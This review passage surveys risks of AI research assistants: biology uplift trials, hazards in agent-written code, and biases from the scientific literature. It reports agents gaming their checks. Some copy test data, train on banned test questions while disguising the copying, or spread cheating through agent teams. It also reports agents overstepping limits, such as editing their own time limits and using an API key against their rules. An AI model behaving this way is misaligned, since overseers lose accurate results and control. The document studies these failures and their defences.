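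Tacit knowledge covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) rank them by how long they take to learn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without. Recognising common failures takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only the foundational skills, so inexperience is a weak barrier.

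The trial partly supports this argument. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, and Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find it difficult. More than half of the people without AI managed it. However, almost everyone failed to complete the whole sequence, despite having eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

Bad advice explains some of those failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, reviewed the AI group's laboratory notebooks and chat transcripts. They concentrated on the DNA assembly, which starts with choosing which pieces of DNA to join, a decision that requires no manual skill.

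About 41% of the people in the AI group who had a workable plan succeeded at the bench, rather than the 21% that the original counts implied. In the original analysis, 60 people in the group requested materials, 56 of them requested the right ones, and 12 finished the task. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Judging by each person's last attempt, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces and another four the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, including the 12 who succeeded.

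If all 60 had started with a sound plan and succeeded at that same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This estimate is generous because the people who found the right plan may also have been better at the hands-on work. Still, it suggests that a model that gave more accurate advice could have had a visible effect on this task with the same inexperienced people in eight weeks.

Novices were also poor at using the models effectively and at noticing mistakes. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people with AI who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 0.492, compared with 0.253 for novices using them. In the Active Site trial, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of the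 AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

Some of these causes may last longer than others. Developers can reduce bad advice by improving the model, and users get better at prompting with practice. Users can overcome a lack of manual skill only through laboratory practice or by having a machine do the work.

### Trained biologists

The Active Site result is weak evidence of how much AI would help trained biologists, because they already have the manual skills and are better able to notice bad advice. Most of the published evidence on trained people consists of written plans.

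In one trial for the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic gave biologists 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The biologists had PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and their protocols were significantly better than those of six people with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures.

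The card also reports 6.6 critical failures for people using Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for an earlier group using the older Opus 4.5. The newer model seems unlikely to have given worse help. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to fit in the 16 hours, while the others had three, and each group had only ten people, so differences of about one failure may mean little. Mythos Preview, working alone as an agent, averaged 4.0 over five runs, which suggests that the biologists added little to what the model could write by itself.

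A protocol with four critical failures won't work any better than one with six if the user follows it as written. Having fewer failures helps only someone who can find and fix the rest, so the same document could help an experienced virologist a lot but a novice hardly at all.

Anthropic asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan a new kind of biological catastrophe. Graders judged that the model had not greatly improved any plan that was likely to succeed. They noticed that the model would elaborate on unworkable ideas without questioning them.

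Two months later, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported a more striking result from a defensive exercise. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with a skilled user of language models, designed a way to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, two of them world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' knowledge advantage.

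Graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI, whereas the teams took 16 hours. Because every team had the model, the exercise could not measure how much time it saved or how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. The exercise did address one weakness of the novice studies by pairing each biologist with someone who knew how to use the model well.

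By August 2026, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, which it described as capabilities the person could not find elsewhere, and it restricted the model's answers on biology for this reason. Anthropic based the conclusion on capability assessments, but its announcement gives no success rates, so readers cannot compare it directly with the Active Site figures. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the trial measured what beginners achieved with mid-2025 models, while Anthropic was judging what a hostile user might achieve with a stronger one.

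### Novices or experts

Whether novices are even the right people to study is a matter of dispute, and the risk ratio cannot settle it. Suppose a group contains $N$ people who intend harm, each with a chance $p_0$ of succeeding without AI. If AI multiplies that chance by the risk ratio $RR$, the expected number of extra successes is

$$N \, p_0 \, (RR - 1)$$

In an invented example, 1,000 malicious novices each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and AI quadruples that chance, which adds 0.3 expected successes. Ten malicious experts each have a 1 in 10 chance, and AI raises it by only half, which adds 0.5. The experts gain more despite the smaller relative increase because their chance was much higher to begin with. But nobody knows the real values of $N$ and $p_0$, and other plausible guesses would make the novices' gain larger.

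The case for studying novices is that there are many of them and a lack of expertise has held them back. Zhang and colleagues argue that models are increasing the number of people with enough rare knowledge to attempt an attack. Novices are also easier to recruit, and their work on an established method is easier to score than original research. The case for studying experts is that they need less help and can correct the model's mistakes, so AI may make them dangerous first. A trial of novices could produce reassuring results while a small team of professionals was already working much faster.

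One of the researchers behind the Active Site trial accepts much of this criticism in reflections published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trial addressed a single threat, a novice trying to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them. The researcher considers studies of expert teams essential, but they are harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success in new research is harder to define, and the work needs closer oversight. The researcher wants pilot studies of expert teams to start now.

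Anthropic's own testers disagree somewhat about who benefits most. Several who tried Mythos Preview concluded that it helps most where the user knows least, though one warned that people may not notice errors outside their own field. In the chemistry tests of Mythos 5, users with more expertise got better results. Both observations could be correct, because a novice may improve more from a low starting point and still end up with a worse plan than an expert.

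Anthropic also sets a separate threshold for each kind of user. The first concerns people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, and the second concerns expert-backed teams that want to make new and far more destructive ones. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether the model had crossed the first threshold, and judged that it had not crossed the second. On that assessment, less expert users who want to make known weapons are the more immediate worry.

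The debate about novices and experts also leaves out people in between, such as a graduate student with two years of laboratory experience. Such a person may have the manual skill to carry out a plan but not the knowledge to design one, which is the gap an AI research assistant seems best able to fill. There appears to be no published laboratory trial of uplift in such people or in experts.

### Newer models and automated laboratories

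The Active Site participants used models that are now well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the novices back, and that the older models handled badly written prompts much worse. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published one.

It is hard to run trials fast enough to keep up with new models. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site was running its study, which cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The researcher writing for METR proposes a new trial about every six months and thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Cheaper tests would be more useful if researchers knew how well those tests predicted laboratory results. Stephen Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia have a grant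 to study this, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

Forecasters who had seen the 2025 result expected slow change. Their median prediction for the AI group was a 7% success rate if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected after their first mistake. Parry and colleagues note that models have improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected.

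Besides using old models, the trial might understate the danger because its participants were still learning to use AI, and a committed attacker may be more persistent than a student paid by the hour. Other features of the trial tend to make it overstate the danger. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the tasks separately, so participants did not have to set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project. The models had no safety classifiers. The control group could not ask other people for help, as a real novice could, which may have made AI look more useful than it would be outside the trial. The 2025 estimate is probably too low for current models, mainly because their advice has improved, but no one has measured by how much.

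Agents that run laboratory equipment could add more to a malicious user's ability than better advice would, because they could do some of the work that novices do badly. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, makes this point about AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn written requests into experiments. The person making the request doesn't need practical skill, but the laboratory still depends on skilled people, who built and configured it, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and dealt with some equipment failures. Its developers did not measure how much a novice would gain from it. An attacker who did not own such a laboratory would have to send requests to people who could refuse them.

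## Risks in the code these systems write and run

Code can do harm as soon as it runs, while a research proposal has no effect until someone acts on it. In Sakana AI's system, nobody reads a script before the harness runs it. A bad script could delete files, overload a shared computer or send private data over the internet before anyone noticed, even if the user meant no harm.

Code can also fail without visible damage. It might run smoothly but carry out a different method from the one in the proposal, or score well on a test without doing the task. Either failure makes the scientific result wrong, so protecting the computer is not enough.

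### Damage while the code runs

The best-known examples date from 2024, when Sakana AI ran the first version of its system with little isolation from the rest of the computer. *The AI Scientist* describes one run in which the system wrote a script that relaunched itself, and the processes multiplied until a person stepped in. In another run, the system saved a copy of the model it was training after every update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments ran over the time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. It also occasionally imported unfamiliar libraries, which is risky because a library is other people's code and runs with the same permissions as the script.

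These incidents look more like careless programming than attempts to escape. But a time limit does little to constrain an agent that can edit the code that sets it. Being able to edit code was also useful, because the developers had forgotten to create a results folder in one of the starting programs, and the agent found and fixed the error in every run that produced a paper. A sensible safeguard would let the agent change its experiment but not the limits placed on it.

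According to *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, serious damage from modern agents seems rare but can be catastrophic. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a way to isolate coding agents, cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation.

### Working code, wrong method

An invented example shows how code can run perfectly and still give a false result. A researcher wants to predict a disease from medical records. The proposal is to remove duplicate records and then split the data into a training set and a test set of 1,000 records. The agent's script splits the data first and then removes duplicates within each set. It runs without an error, but 400 of the test records also appear in the training set. Suppose the trained model remembers those 400 perfectly and gets 70% of the others right.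 Its measured accuracy is

$$0.4 \times 1.00 + 0.6 \times 0.70 = 0.82$$

The researcher reports 82% accuracy, but the model would be right about only 70% of new patients. Researchers call this data leakage, because information from the test has leaked into the training.

A similar problem affected the manuscript from Sakana AI's system that passed workshop review. Yamada and colleagues found that its script drew the training and test sets at random from the same source without checking for repeats, so about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set. The team had chosen its manuscripts partly by checking that the code ran and implemented the idea, but that check did not rule out overlap. The manuscript reported that a training technique did not help a model generalise to new problems, so the overlap did not produce a false success. However, it could have hidden a real benefit, because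 a test with so many repeats partly measures memory.

*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark of 212 tasks in which models had to implement new machine-learning methods. The best model got 37.3% right, and 58.6% of the errors were semantic, meaning the code ran but did the wrong thing. The benchmark dates from 2025 and models have improved a lot since, so the accuracy figure is out of date. But semantic errors produce no error message for the model to act on, so they may make up most of the errors that remain in newer systems.

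An agent can also spoil work that was correct when someone checked it. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* gives the example of a project in which step 2 creates a data file that step 8 uses. If an agent later changes the script for step 2 without telling anyone, the researcher won't know that the result of step 8 is out of date.

Automated tests catch some of these errors, but they can give false confidence. In the invented example, a test that looked for duplicates within each set would pass, because the duplicates are in different sets. False confidence is especially likely when one agent writes both the code and the tests, since it may misunderstand the task the same way in both. One way to check the tests is to break the code on purpose, for example by reversing a "less than" sign, and see whether a test fails. If no test fails, the tests were not checking that part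 of the code.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Now suppose the agent splits the records correctly and its program scores 70%, but the harness accepts only programs that score at least 80%. The agent then copies 400 of the test records into the training set and scores 82%. The earlier 82% came from misunderstanding the method, but this one comes from reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. A fresh test set that the agent never sees would expose the inflated score in both cases.

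Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, measured how often agents take such shortcuts when they don't have to. They gave seven agents prediction tasks with a planted leak. In one task, each answer followed the formula

$$y = \beta^{\top} x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is the information about a record, $\beta$ is the real pattern to learn, and $b_e$ is an offset shared by all records from the same source, such as a single device. An agent could learn $\beta$, or it could look up other records from the same source and copy their average answer. The lookup raised the score on the visible test but was useless on a hidden test with new sources.

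Overall, 57.1% of runs ended in reward hacking. Some of these cases are debatable, because half the prompts asked only for a high score, and a human analyst might also have used the source labels. The other half warned against leaks, including the use of source labels, and the rate with those prompts was still 54.0%. The agents often mentioned the shortcut or questioned the method while using it, so many of the cases were not simple oversights.

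*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours to train a small language model to do well on a benchmark. The rules banned training on the test questions, but several agents did so. An AI judge flagged Claude Opus 4.6, the agent with the best average score, 12 times in 84 runs. In one case, Claude had renamed functions in the test problems, which made the copying harder to spot. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may break rules more often because they are better at finding ways to do so. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no violations, so a high score does not require cheating.

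A harness can inflate results even if every script reports its own result accurately. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and a version of Sakana AI's system and found that both favoured experiments with good test results when choosing what to report. Suppose 20 programs with a true accuracy of 70% each take a test of 1,000 records. If their errors are independent, the best one will score about 73% by luck alone, so a paper that reports only that program will overstate its accuracy.

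### Cheating in teams of agents

Many research systems now use teams of agents that read and build on each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether cheating spreads in such teams. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions banned tampering with the tests or writing special code for them, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Breaking these rules to pass the faulty test counted as cheating.

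When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' programs, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the cheats arose naturally and some problems may have been easier to cheat on. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many cheats the record contained, and a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%. The 44% rate was probably so high because agents had read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

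The table shows how several changes affected the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| Change | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the record | 44% | 96% |
| A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A note that the test was faulty | 95% | 81% |
| One warning from an honest teammate, before any acceptance | 76% | 15% |
| Two such warnings | 76% | 2.5% |

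The timing of a warning mattered a great deal. When it came after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record also cheated. Vaid offers two explanations, which could both be true. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, and they may learn from the record a method that passes when every honest attempt has failed.

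Cheating also carried over to new problems. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

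The main implication for teams of research agents is that testing each agent alone is not enough. If a program scores highest because it cheats, a harness that builds on the highest-scoring program could also spread the cheat efficiently. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before then. Starting a fresh agent for each new task might also help.

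The exact percentages may not carry over to real research. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems that nobody could pass honestly. Real projects usually have an honest way to make progress, which might make agents less likely to cheat. But two of the three tasks that Prasad and colleagues used had an honest solution, and agents took the shortcut in most runs of both.

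### Limits on what agents can do

Developers can limit the damage by running an agent's code in isolation, usually in a container or a virtual machine. Both give the code its own files and restrict its contact with the rest of the computer. A virtual machine also has its own operating system, which makes it harder to break out of. *AutoResearchClaw* uses a new container for each experiment and deletes it afterwards. The code runs without administrator rights. It can use the internet to install software and fetch data, but the system cuts the connection before the experiment starts. These measures protect the researcher's other files and make it hard for a script to send data out. They do not protect anything inside the container, and a flaw in the isolation software could let code escape.

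Least privilege means giving an agent only the files, tools and permissions that its task requires. A written rule is a poor substitute, as an incident in tests by Rank and colleagues shows. The agents had access to a digital key for OpenAI's paid service because the scoring program needed it, and their instructions banned any other use. After about two and a half hours, one agent noted the ban. At about seven hours, after many failed attempts, it used the key to generate training data, probably because the rule was no longer in the text the model could see. If the scoring program had run elsewhere with its own key, the agent could not have broken the rule. The same approach can keep test answers out of the agent's reach. But some tasks require risky permissions, and an agent can still misuse the access it legitimately has.

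Resource caps would have stopped the runaway processes and the terabyte of saved files. The system in *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) lets its coding agent choose a time limit up to a fixed ceiling, and also caps storage. In *Scientist World* (2026), agents must submit requests for computing jobs, and the system checks each request against a budget before running the job. Caps do little against harm that needs few resources, such as deleting a folder or leaking a password.

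Logs help people find out what went wrong. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* recommends a timestamped record of every file change, which would reveal the altered script in step 2. Logs also help with auditing a paper's claims. When Luo and colleagues used a language model to look for flaws in AI-generated research, it was right 51% of the time when given only the paper and 74% when also given the logs and code. An agent should not be able to edit its own log. Even a complete log is useful only if someone reads it, and that usually happens after the damage is done.

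The harness can pause for a person's approval before actions that are too serious to leave to an automatic check, such as deleting original data, spending money, contacting people outside the project or operating laboratory equipment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent among ten principles for managing agents, along with least privilege and auditability. Approval can prevent an irreversible mistake if the person understands the request, but people who are asked too often will start approving requests without checking them. Reviewers also miss errors that look like routine work. Few would think to stop a script that splits a set of medical records and then removes the duplicates, even though this order can leave copies of the same record in both parts.

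## Biases carried over from the scientific literature

An assistant can carry out its plan perfectly and still propose a poor study, because it gets most of its information about a subject from published papers and can repeat their biases. These papers are a skewed sample of what scientists have tried. Researchers publish successes more readily than failures, cite famous work more than equally good obscure work, and sometimes keep citing papers that journals have withdrawn.

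Publication bias means that studies with failed or null results are less likely to be published. Popularity bias favours papers and topics that already get a lot of attention, whether or not they are more reliable. Language and regional bias favours work in English or from the few countries that publish most. Reliance on retracted or weak work means treating a paper as good evidence when a journal has withdrawn it, or when its methods could not support its conclusions. These biases can combine. For example, the first three all make a null result in a little-read Portuguese journal harder to find.

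A model picks up some of the literature's biases in training, and a search tool adds more when it selects papers for the model to read. The system may then rank papers or ideas by citations. Developers may also reward the model for ideas that resemble accepted or highly cited papers, which trains it to reproduce those biases.

### How failed tests disappear

Suppose 100 laboratories each test a treatment that does nothing, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. About five laboratories will find a benefit and 95 will not. If all five positive results reach a journal but only a third of the null results do, the record contains five positive papers and about 32 null ones. The share of positive papers is

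$$\frac{5}{5 + 32} \approx 0.135$$

A system that read every paper would see a success rate of 13.5% when the true rate was 5%. The system might treat this record as complete and calculate the chance of at least five successes in 37 tests if the treatment did nothing. That chance is about 3.6%, so by the usual 5% standard, the system would conclude that the treatment works, even though most of the papers report failure.

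Assistants rarely read every paper, and searching can make the skew worse. If each positive paper is twice as likely as a null one to appear in the search results, the positive share of what the assistant reads rises to about 10/42, or 24%. *Dead Science Walking* gives two reasons to expect searches to favor positive papers. A query phrased as a hypothesis resembles the abstracts of papers that support it, and authors often leave negative findings out of the title and abstract, which are the parts that search tools scan.

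The assistant then summarises what it found. *Dead Science Walking* cites a study in which language models overgeneralised scientific claims in 26% to 73% of their summaries, and were nearly five times as likely as people to do so. If an AI judge then scores confident, novel claims higher, it will discard more of the cautious ones. The paper assumes that searching amplifies the bias 1.4 times, writing 1.3 times and judging 1.2 times, and multiplies these figures to estimate that the whole system amplifies it 2.18 times. The evidence supports the direction of each effect, but nobody has measured their size in a working assistant.

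The assumption that only a third of null results get published is realistic for at least some fields. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, in which researchers did not write up about two-thirds of the null results. Lee also cites a comparison in psychology, where 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, a format that guarantees publication whatever the result. This gap is too large to dismiss, although some of it may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas.

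Ego depletion, the idea that using self-control temporarily uses it up, is an example of how bias in the literature could affect a proposal. Many early experiments supported the idea, but a large multi-laboratory replication in 2016 found little sign of the effect. *Dead Science Walking* describes a hypothetical assistant that finds only the earlier papers and proposes new ways to improve self-control based on them. The references would all be real and the summaries could be accurate, so a user from another field might not recognise the problem, though a psychologist probably would.

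### Whether models expect too much success

Lee hypothesizes that a model trained mostly on successes would overestimate the chance that a new experiment will succeed. This seems plausible, but Lee had not tested it. In the test Lee proposes, researchers would give models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, hide the outcomes, and compare the models' predicted success rates with what happened. Three related studies have mixed results.

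A model can overrate its own abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometry. On the 87 conjectures in the main analysis, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3%. The model had chosen problems on which it gave itself at least a 50% chance, which favours problems it overrates, so the gap might be smaller on a random set. An overestimate of its skill at proofs also need not come from publication bias.

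In biology, models made the opposite mistake. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models related experimental results and asked for the probability of a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both gave probabilities that were too low on average. However, the team had built the test so that exactly half the hypotheses were true. Most drugs don't affect most genes, so a low estimate might be sensible outside the benchmark.

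The same study found that every model without extra training revised its estimates too much in response to each new piece of evidence. This weakness matters more for publication bias, because a search that returns mostly positive results could badly skew such a model's estimate, even if it started out modest.

The closest thing to a direct test comes from economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans of studies, nearly all randomised trials, whose results came out after the models' training data ended, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. On 862 questions, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a simple guess based on the average effect in the other papers. The line of best fit between its forecasts and the reported effects had a slope of 0.86, close to the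 1 that perfect calibration would give, whereas a strong belief in success should have made the forecasts much too large.

This is good evidence against a large bias in forecasts of this kind. But Vivalt could only use trials with public results. If economists are slower to release disappointing findings, the reported effects are too positive, and a model with the same bias would look accurate. Clinical trial registries would allow a stricter test if they recorded the outcome of every trial, including unpublished ones.

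### Which papers models cite

A model's choice of references shows which parts of the literature it draws on. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. He requested classic papers in some prompts and recent ones in others, and each model answered several times. An automated check searched three scholarly databases for the 69,557 citations the models produced.

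The share of fabricated references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 by Naser's main measure. This measure is too strict, because it counts a reference as fabricated unless its title, authors and year closely match a known paper. Near matches that were probably real made up 58.3% of the rejected references. Naser had another model look up 75 of these online, and 71 were real papers. If near matches count as real, the range falls to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and the overall rate falls from about 42% to about 17%.

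However, the overall error rate may be too low, because it apparently includes answers to prompts that gave the models a list of papers to choose from. That would explain why the error rates Naser reports for classic papers (55.0%) and recent papers (74.1%) are both well above the overall rate. All ten models did worse on recent papers, which are less likely to appear often in their training data.

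Naser also concludes that models do not fabricate references spontaneously, because none of 3,030 answers to a control prompt contained a formal citation. But the control prompt told the models not to cite anything, so this result shows only that they followed instructions.

The real references were skewed too. Depending on the model, 77% to 92% were open access, meaning free to read, compared with about 50% to 55% of all literature. The median reference had between 359 and 1,133 citations, while typical papers in these fields have 50 to 100. The high citation counts are partly explained by the prompts, which were worded to request important, influential or significant work. This wording less easily explains the high share of open-access papers, although famous papers may be free more often. Naser suspects that the cause is the larger amount of free literature in the models' training data.

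GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had the lowest fabrication rates on the main measure but the strongest preference for free and highly cited papers. A system can therefore fabricate fewer references without giving a more balanced picture of its field.

Naser tested only small and mid-sized models, and none could search. Current research assistants usually can search, and a recent audit of ScientistTwo found no fabricated references. Searching makes it much easier for an assistant to avoid inventing a paper, but a search tool that ranks results by citation count would still favour famous work. Fabricated references have also entered the literature. *Dead Science Walking* cites a report of 100 of them in 51 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. An assistant that copies a reference list without checking it could spread them further.

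### Rewarding past success

Popularity has a stronger effect when developers use it as a reward. The idea generator that Tong and colleagues trained with their citation-based judge shows how. For each starting paper, it produces a group of $G$ ideas, and the judge compares every pair. The reward for idea $i$ is the share of comparisons it wins:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is 1 if idea $i$ beats idea $j$ and 0 if it loses. In a group of eight, an idea that beats five of the other seven earns 5/7, or about 0.71. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce ideas like the winners.

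Even a slight preference in the judge can have a large effect. Suppose the judge picks the more fashionable of two equally good ideas 60% of the time. Fashionable ideas will earn higher rewards in group after group, so the generator will produce more and more of them. The training penalty for drifting too far from the original model limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

The judge's 30-billion-parameter version picked the more cited paper in 83.1% of pairs from 2025, after its training period. But a paper can attract citations because it is correct, useful, or on a popular topic. In one published example, the judge favoured a paper partly for its broad topic and "citation momentum". These are reasonable predictors of attention, but weak evidence of whether a finding is true. A reward based on past acceptance has a similar problem, because it favours whatever reviewers liked before, including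 positive results.

### Which topics models score highly

Some systems ask a language model to judge quality directly, which avoids counting citations but can introduce the model's own biases. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (September 2026), Thelwall tested for such biases using 73,489 articles from 15 health and life-science journals. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each article's quality from 1 to 4, five times from the title and abstract and five times from the full text. Thelwall then compared the words in the higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves, correcting for the number of words tested.

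GPT-OSS-120B gave higher scores to articles about viruses, genes and cells than to those about patients, students and surveys. The word "virus" appeared in 8.7% of the higher-scoring half and 3.2% of the lower-scoring half, while "questionnaire" appeared in 1.8% and 5.3%. Style also mattered, as "we" appeared in 55.5% of the higher-scoring half and 39.1% of the lower-scoring half. Similar differences appeared within individual journals, so differences in how selective journals are do not alone explain them.

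These patterns do not prove bias, because Thelwall had no expert scores for the same articles. The virus papers may have been better. In the UK's 2021 national research assessment, human experts also tended to give lower scores to education and qualitative research.

The disagreements between the models are stronger evidence of bias. GPT-OSS-120B gave relatively high scores to virus research, and Gemma to machine learning and randomised trials. If both models' scores are meant to measure the same quality, at least one model must be systematically wrong about some topics. Each model's relative scores for some topics also changed when it was given the full text instead of the abstract. Larger models may disagree less, but they could still all share a bias.

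The test used finished articles, and a model might judge proposals differently. Still, a system that uses one of these models to rank its ideas could suggest fewer surveys and more virus research for reasons unrelated to their value.

There is less evidence on language and regional bias. GPT-OSS-120B gave lower average scores to articles that mentioned Romania or Saudi Arabia in the title or abstract. The cause may be the type of study, since authors often name the country when they report a small local survey. GPT-OSS-120B also scored articles that mentioned China higher than Gemma did. Thelwall suggests that politics or differences in training data may explain this, but cannot tell which model is biased.

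Mugaanyi and colleagues, cited by Naser, checked 3,451 citations from four models and found that more than 80% were fabricated when the prompt mentioned a lower-income country. If this still happens in newer models, an assistant could give a much less reliable account of malaria in a poor country than of heart disease in a rich one. None of these studies tested whether assistants overlook good work in languages other than English.

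### Retracted and weak papers

An AI assistant may rely on a retracted paper without knowing that it was retracted. *Dead Science Walking* cites a test in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised other concerns. None of the reports mentioned the retractions or concerns. In another test, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted articles about stem cells in their answers. These are older models, and a newer system with a search tool could look up each paper's status. It would need to make that check separately, because a copy saved before the retraction doesn't show that the paper was retracted.

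Most weak papers never get retracted. Lee cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. Of these, 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims were based on comparing machine learning with a weak version of the standard method. An assistant that accepted the papers' claims would recommend machine learning for nearly every such problem, and might cite dozens of papers with the same flaw in support.

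AI-written papers can make weak evidence look stronger. If several assistants read the same biased literature and reach the same conclusion, a later system may treat their papers as independent confirmation. In the example of the ineffective treatment, ten AI-written papers that repeated the positive finding would raise that finding's share of the record from 13.5% to about 32% without any new tests. *Dead Science Walking* calls one version of this "replication laundering", in which one system makes a claim, another cites it, and the citation then appears to confirm the claim. The paper presents this as a risk and gives no actual case of it.

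### Narrower science

If many scientists use tools with the same biases, science could concentrate on fewer topics. The best-known evidence is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), a preprint that Hao, Xu and colleagues later published in *Nature*. The team used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers involved AI. According to Physics World, the papers dated from 1980 to 2025 and covered physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine.

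Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics shrank by 4.63% with AI use, and engagement between scientists fell by 22%, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. AI may thus help individual careers while narrowing the overall search for new ideas.

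Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. For example, ambitious scientists may both adopt AI sooner and prefer popular topics. Most of the period studied came before language models could plan research, so the findings mainly concern older kinds of AI. The narrowing is plausibly explained by such tools working best where plenty of data already exists. If so, assistants that gather new data might narrow research less. A narrower focus also has benefits, according to the preprint, since more people working on one question can check and extend each other's results.

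AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind tool that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, seems to have broadened research. Its predictions include many proteins that nobody had studied in detail. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the first group rose by 15% to 40% relative to the second, but early drug development showed no such shift. AlphaFold made obscure proteins easier to study, whereas a tool that recommends highly cited papers steers researchers toward familiar topics.

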